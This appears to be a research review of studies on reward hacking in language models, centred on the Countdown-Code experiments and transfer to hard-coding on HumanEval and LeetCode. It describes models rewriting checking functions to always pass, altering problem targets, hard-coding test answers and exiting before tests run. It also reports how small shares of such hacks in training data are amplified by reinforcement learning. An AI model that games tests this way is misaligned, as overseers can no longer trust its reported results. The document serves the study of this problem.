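*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied a more realistic case, in which a few exploits pass a filter undetected. The task is an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and another with a function that checks the answer. It returns edited versions of both files.

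The model can cheat by making the checking function always return True or by changing the problem. One model was asked to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It failed to find an expression, so it changed the target to 175 and answered 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

For each attempt, the researchers checked whether the returned test passed and whether the expression reached the original target with the original numbers. A computer can do the second check exactly. They counted an attempt as a hack if it passed the first check but failed the second.

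For the fine-tuning data, they collected about 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the returned test. This is the same selection rule as in rejection sampling, except that a stronger model wrote the examples. About 1.2% of the kept attempts, or roughly 190, were hacks. o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it could not find a solution. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models with three to eight billion parameters on this data, then trained them further with reinforcement learning that rewarded a passing test. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were:

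| Training | Hacking rate |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | Did not learn to hack |
| Fine-tuning on the kept attempts | Nearly zero |
| Fine-tuning on the kept attempts, then reinforcement learning | 96% |
| Fine-tuning without the hacks, then reinforcement learning | Near zero |

The claim that about 1% contamination is enough rests on the last two rows. They differ only in whether the fine-tuning data included the hacks, so the hacks almost certainly caused the difference in results. Without them, the model also ended up solving about 78% of the problems honestly, the best result of any condition.

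The claim does not hold for fine-tuning alone or for every model. Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever hacked, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Two other models learned to hack through reinforcement learning without seeing any examples.

Reinforcement learning can't reinforce hacking in a model that never hacks, but it can when the model hacks too rarely for anyone to notice. Suppose the fine-tuned model hacks once in 1,000 attempts. With 32 problems per step and eight attempts at each, it produces about one hack every four steps. If the hack passes and the other seven attempts at that problem fail, GRPO gives the hack an advantage of about +2.65, roughly twice what each passing attempt gets when three of eight pass.

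Khalifa and colleagues then varied the share of hacks in sets of 2,000 examples. Llama 3.2 3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% whether the share was 5%, 10% or 20%, but it reached that rate sooner when the share was higher. A 5% share led to a hacking rate of about 19% in Qwen2.5-3B and about 40% in Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. At 10% and 20%, both Qwen models reached about 45% to 52%.

The share of hacks seems to matter more than their number. Llama 3.2 3B stayed below 20% after training on the full set, which had about 190 hacks, but reached 80% after training on 2,000 examples, only 100 of them hacks. However, the full set also gave it more practice at the game, which would leave fewer failures where a hack could help.

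All of these smaller sets contained hacks, so they don't show what fine-tuning on 2,000 clean examples would have done. Qwen2.5-3B hacked about 60% of the time with reinforcement learning alone, but 19% of the time after fine-tuning on a set with 5% hacks. This suggests that the correct examples in that set discouraged hacking more than the hacks encouraged it.

These hacks passed only because o4-mini had changed the files, not because of a gap in test coverage. The original checking function rejects every wrong answer, so a filter that restored the files before grading would have rejected all the hacks. The experiment doesn't show that training data with 1% partial solutions would have a similar effect.

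### Transfer to hard-coding on other problems

Khalifa and colleagues also tested for hard-coding on HumanEval and on LeetCodeDataset, a collection of problems from LeetCode. They showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. A judge model checked the programs that passed the visible tests for copied test values or constant answers. Ordinary mistakes, such as a sorting solution that missed one boundary condition, did not count as hard-coding. The table gives the hard-coded share of the programs that passed the visible tests.

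| Model | HumanEval, before reinforcement learning | HumanEval, after | LeetCodeDataset, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% (original model) | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% (original model) | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3% (after fine-tuning) | 17% | 10% |

In one HumanEval task, Qwen3-8B was given tests for the inputs `[1, 2, 3]` and `[1, 4, 9]`. It hard-coded the expected answer for each and returned 0 for any other input. The fine-tuning examples had mainly taught the models a different technique, disabling the checking function. This is the best evidence so far that training on a narrow set of exploits can teach a model a general tendency to exploit tests.

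The prompt may have encouraged the behaviour, because it used the same two-file format as the arithmetic game and said that only passing the test function counted. The rates could also have risen because the models wrote fewer honest programs that passed. But for this alone to raise Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate from 3% to 38%, the number of such programs would have to fall about twentyfold.

Larger penalties for hacks in the arithmetic game reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hard-coding rate from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCodeDataset. This suggests that the rewarded hacks caused much of the hard-coding. The judge model's verdicts agreed moderately to substantially with those of human reviewers.

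Khursheed and colleagues found a similar increase after reinforcement learning in coding environments that reward exploits. On the LiveCodeBench problems in ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the task, gpt-oss-20b's exploitation rate rose from 3% to 38%. The rate rose only slightly on the repository tasks and on School of Reward Hacks. Versions first trained never to game an evaluation still learned to exploit the coding tasks. These rates include special-casing, which isn't counted separately.

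In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 LiveCodeBench problems with incorrect tests. In the runs where the model learned to exploit the tests, its exploit rate reached nearly 100%. But the system prompt hinted at the available exploits, which included hard-coding and ending the program before any test ran. Jose and Stastny also measured this rate during training, so it is weaker evidence that the habit carries over to new problems.

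### What would make the habit spread

The share of exploits in the training set is the best-tested influence on whether models learn them, but most of the tests used exploits that change the test files, not hard-coding. For hard-coded programs, Wichers and colleagues tried shares of 0%, 50% and 100%. A weak filter might produce a training set in which only a few percent of programs are hard-coded, and there seem to be no results for shares that low.

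The overall share of bad examples can also hide their concentration on hard problems. Suppose a model draws 100 samples for each of 90 easy problems and ten hard ones, and the tests accept only correct programs and hard-coded ones.

| | Correct samples per problem | Hard-coded samples per problem | Hard-coded share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 easy problems | 60 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 10 hard problems | 1 | 1 | 50% |
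| All problems | – | – | 1.8% |

Only a small share of the whole training set is hard-coded, but half of the examples for hard problems are. A model could learn from this to solve easy problems properly and hard-code answers when it can't find a solution. The hacks in Countdown-Code had this pattern, because o4-mini cheated when it couldn't find a solution.

Hard-coding should be less likely to spread if correct programs outnumber hard-coded ones for the same problem. After training on nine correct programs and one hard-coded program for a problem, a model that reproduced those proportions exactly would hard-code 10% of the time, while a model that always gave its most probable kind of answer would give a correct program. No experiment discussed here varies this ratio for individual problems. The result for Qwen2.5-3B suggests that correct examples help, but it comes from comparing whole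 training sets.

Visible tests should make hard-coding much easier to learn. If the training prompt contains the tests, a model can learn to copy the expected outputs from the prompt, and this one rule fits every hard-coded program. Without the tests, the outputs look arbitrary, and the model can only memorise them for each problem. This fits the "if" statements that van der Vleuten saw during self-training with visible tests. ImpossibleBench showed that hiding the tests prevents most exploitation, but didn't show whether it changes what a model learns. None of these studies tested this directly by fine-tuning two copies of a model on the same hard-coded programs, with the tests in the prompt for only one, and then giving both copies new problems with visible tests.

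A shortcut that works on many problems should also spread more easily than one that works on a single problem. In *Steering RL Training* (2025), Wong, Engels and Nanda gave a model coding problems on which it could define its own evaluation function. After reinforcement learning, it exploited this loophole about 79% of the time, compared with about 0% for a model trained without the loophole. Copying visible answers works on almost as many problems, but the faulty rule in the partial solution to `remove_Occ` is of little use on others. It is plausible that general shortcuts spread more easily, but nobody seems to have tested this by training on equal numbers of general and problem-specific shortcuts.

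### The missing experiment over several rounds

No published study appears to have run several rounds of self-training with weak and strong test suites and counted the hard-coded programs in each round. *EvolveCoder* (2026) has the closest design, with several rounds of reinforcement learning and tests that change along the way. Its average benchmark score rose by 2.4 points to 49.0 by the third round, but that score doesn't show how many failures were hard-coded.

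The low rate after fine-tuning in Countdown-Code offers only limited reassurance about later rounds. If a model never produces a genuine solution to a problem, even one hard-coded program that passes the tests will supply all of that problem's training examples in the next round. A study of later rounds would have to measure whether the model then hard-codes more often on other problems.
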